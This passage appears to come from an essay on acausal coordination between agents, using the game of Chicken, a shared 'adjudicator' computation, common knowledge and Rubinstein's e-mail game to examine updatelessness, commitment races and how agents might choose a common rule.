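R can be small enough for Alice and Bob to both understand completely, even if neither understands the other or itself. Alice and Bob may have different designers, but R is the same computation wherever it runs, so it can reason as exact copies do and treat its output as determining what happens in both places. On this account, R does the acausal coordinating, so it would need something like functional decision theory, while Alice and Bob would not.

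The updateless theories left open how much a procedure should know before it chooses a policy. The proposed answer is to build R from the agents' common knowledge about each other and leave everything else as input to the policy. Suppose both drivers know the payoffs and know that one is coming from the north and the other from the east. R takes these facts as given and selects a policy, such as "from the north, drive straight; from the east, swerve". Each driver then applies the policy to its own direction. There is only one R, so it breaks the tie between the two best policies in the same way for both drivers.

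A different group of agents would have different knowledge in common and would need a different adjudicator. The right amount of updatelessness therefore depends on the group, so an agent could not choose one amount for all its dealings. R also takes into account how much influence each agent has granted it, as long as the agents know this in common.

### Committing before the answer is known

Under the proposal, Alice decides whether to follow R's recommendation before she knows what it is.

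Suppose R uses the digit of pi, and Alice vetoes R's instructions to swerve and drives straight instead. If Bob always obeys, she gets 4 half the time and crashes the other half, for an average of 2, which is less than the 2.5 she would get by always obeying. Her veto helps her only if Bob foresees it and always swerves, so it is another attempt to commit first. If both drivers veto instructions to swerve, they always crash.

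Chicken is an easy test, because once both drivers accept R, neither gains by disobeying it. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, R would recommend that both players cooperate, but either could gain by defecting while the other obeyed, so only the prior commitment would keep them cooperating.

Accepting R early is also supposed to prevent commitment races. Two drivers who don't yet know the digit have no reason to rush, since R is worth 2.5 to each of them. On this view, races happen when agents fail to establish a contract.

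A commenter on *Who's afraid of acausal trades*, a 2026 post, similarly argues that updateless policy selection is good at exploiting coordination that already exists, as it does among one agent's instances, but doesn't help separate agents establish any. To establish coordination, an agent has to let a new computation influence its decisions, which is a kind of updating. The commenter thinks an agent should choose a contract based on its values, without considering the specific consequences of accepting it, which are usually unknown until everyone has signed. The contract can then be updateless even though signing it was not. It may also have values of its own, and its policy can depend on who has signed, which gives each signatory some influence over the others.

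### How much the agents must know about each other

*Common knowledge* is a demanding condition because it requires that two agents both know something, both know that they both know it, and so on without end. Exchanging messages may never produce it. *Supplement to Common Knowledge* (Vanderschraaf and Sillari, 2022) gives the proof for Ariel Rubinstein's e-mail game. Two players, Lizzi and Joanna, would each get 2 if both chose B. A player who chooses B alone gets −4, and a player who chooses A gets 0. Lizzi knows that B has become worthwhile, and her computer sends a message saying so to Joanna's. The computers then confirm each message automatically, but each message has a small probability ε of getting lost.

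Suppose Lizzi's last message has gone unconfirmed. Either that message was lost or Joanna's confirmation was. The probability that her own message was lost is

*z* = ε / (ε + (1 − ε)ε) = 1 / (2 − ε),

which is always more than one half. If a Joanna who had received one message fewer would choose A, then B is worth at most −4*z* + 2(1 − *z*) = 2 − 6*z* to Lizzi. With ε at 1%, that is about −1.02, so she chooses A. The same reasoning applies to Joanna, and it starts from the case in which she has received nothing and chooses A. However many confirmations arrive, both players choose A.

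Sbardolini (2024), in *Who's afraid of common knowledge?*, accepts that ordinary people do not have common knowledge. He attributes it to ideally rational people, who differ from us in kind, so theories about them do not predict what we will do. An adjudicator that required strict common knowledge might therefore be useless to real agents. The adjudicator proposal does make common knowledge easier to approximate, because Alice and Bob need to share knowledge only of R and a few facts about the game, not of each other's whole procedures.

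A commenter on *Contra Common Knowledge* suggests that people often fail to coordinate because they make conditional statements when they could commit. For example, two friends each say they will go to the bar if the other does. Either could end the exchange by saying "I'm going". An agent that accepts R unconditionally makes much the same kind of commitment, but in the acausal case the other agents don't hear it.

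A critic of the adjudicator proposal asked how Alice could know that an agent as large and complicated as Bob follows R and won't laugh at her for following it. Distant agents can't check what the other has agreed to, as agents who meet repeatedly can. The reply was that Alice only has to follow R, and R must work out how many agents of the relevant kind follow it, much as an *assurance contract* takes effect only if enough people sign. The critic found this too abstract to be convincing.

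To calculate the risk in Chicken, let *c* be the probability that Bob follows the same R, and suppose that otherwise he drives straight.

| Alice's policy | Expected payoff | If *c* = 0.2 | If *c* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Follow R** | 0.5 + 2*c* | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| **Always swerve** | 1 + 0.5*c* | 1.1 | 1.25 |
| **Always drive straight** | 2*c* | 0.4 | 1.0 |

Following R is the best of the three options when *c* is above one third. Alice needs a reason to think that Bob has picked the same adjudicator from all those available to him, but she does not need certainty, let alone common knowledge.

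### Who picks the adjudicator

Suppose Alice can follow an adjudicator that always sends her straight and makes Bob swerve, one that does the reverse, or one that uses the digit of pi. Bob has the same choice. The payoffs are:

| | Bob follows the one favouring Alice | Bob follows the digit | Bob follows the one favouring Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice follows the one favouring Alice** | 4, 1 | 2, 0.5 | 0, 0 |
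| **Alice follows the digit** | 3, 1.5 | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.5, 2 |
| **Alice follows the one favouring Bob** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 3 | 1, 4 |

The four corner cells form the original game of Chicken, with insisting on one's own adjudicator in place of driving straight. All three cells in which the drivers follow the same adjudicator are equilibria. The drivers therefore face the selection problem again, this time over adjudicators, and a driver can try to win by committing first to the adjudicator that favours it.

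The new game is easier in one way, because the adjudicator that uses the digit treats the drivers alike, so two agents looking for a rule both could accept might each think of it. But there are many digits, and either parity could mean that Alice goes first. Similarly, a commenter on *Who's afraid of acausal trades* says that proposing any one trading partner neglects any number of rivals who would want something different, just as Pascal's wager neglects all the other gods.

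Under the proposal, agents should give some influence to many contracts at once, and those who cannot communicate might find the same contracts by favouring simple algorithms. That would help if they measured simplicity in the same way, but their measures depend on their priors, which is where Demski located the difficulty. He tentatively suggested that agents might *learn* to be updateless, and carefully construct their veils of ignorance from what they have found out about the world. Veils made that way are more likely to match. An adjudicator built from common knowledge also relies on shared experience, so it is of little use to agents who have none.

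Even experienced agents might never correct a mistake about each other. Suppose Alice expects Bob to ignore the digit, so she always swerves. Bob would have followed the digit if he had expected her to follow it, but he foresees that she will swerve, so he drives straight. Her belief about what he would have done is false, but she never sees evidence against it in the game. Agents that occasionally experimented at random might discover such mistakes, but their experiments could also disrupt an arrangement that was working.

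If Alice and Bob share no adjudicator, Alice still has to decide how to respond to a bully, a driver who always goes straight. One suggestion is that she sometimes go straight too. If she does so 40% of the time, Bob averages 2.4 by always going straight, slightly less than the 2.5 he would get by following the digit with her. He then has no reason to become a bully if he can foresee her policy. Against a Bob who is a bully anyway, Alice averages 0.6, less than the 1 she would get by always swerving. The policy also depends on her idea of a fair outcome. If Bob sincerely thinks the driver from the east should go first, he will see Alice as the bully and can use the same policy to punish her for insisting on the coin.
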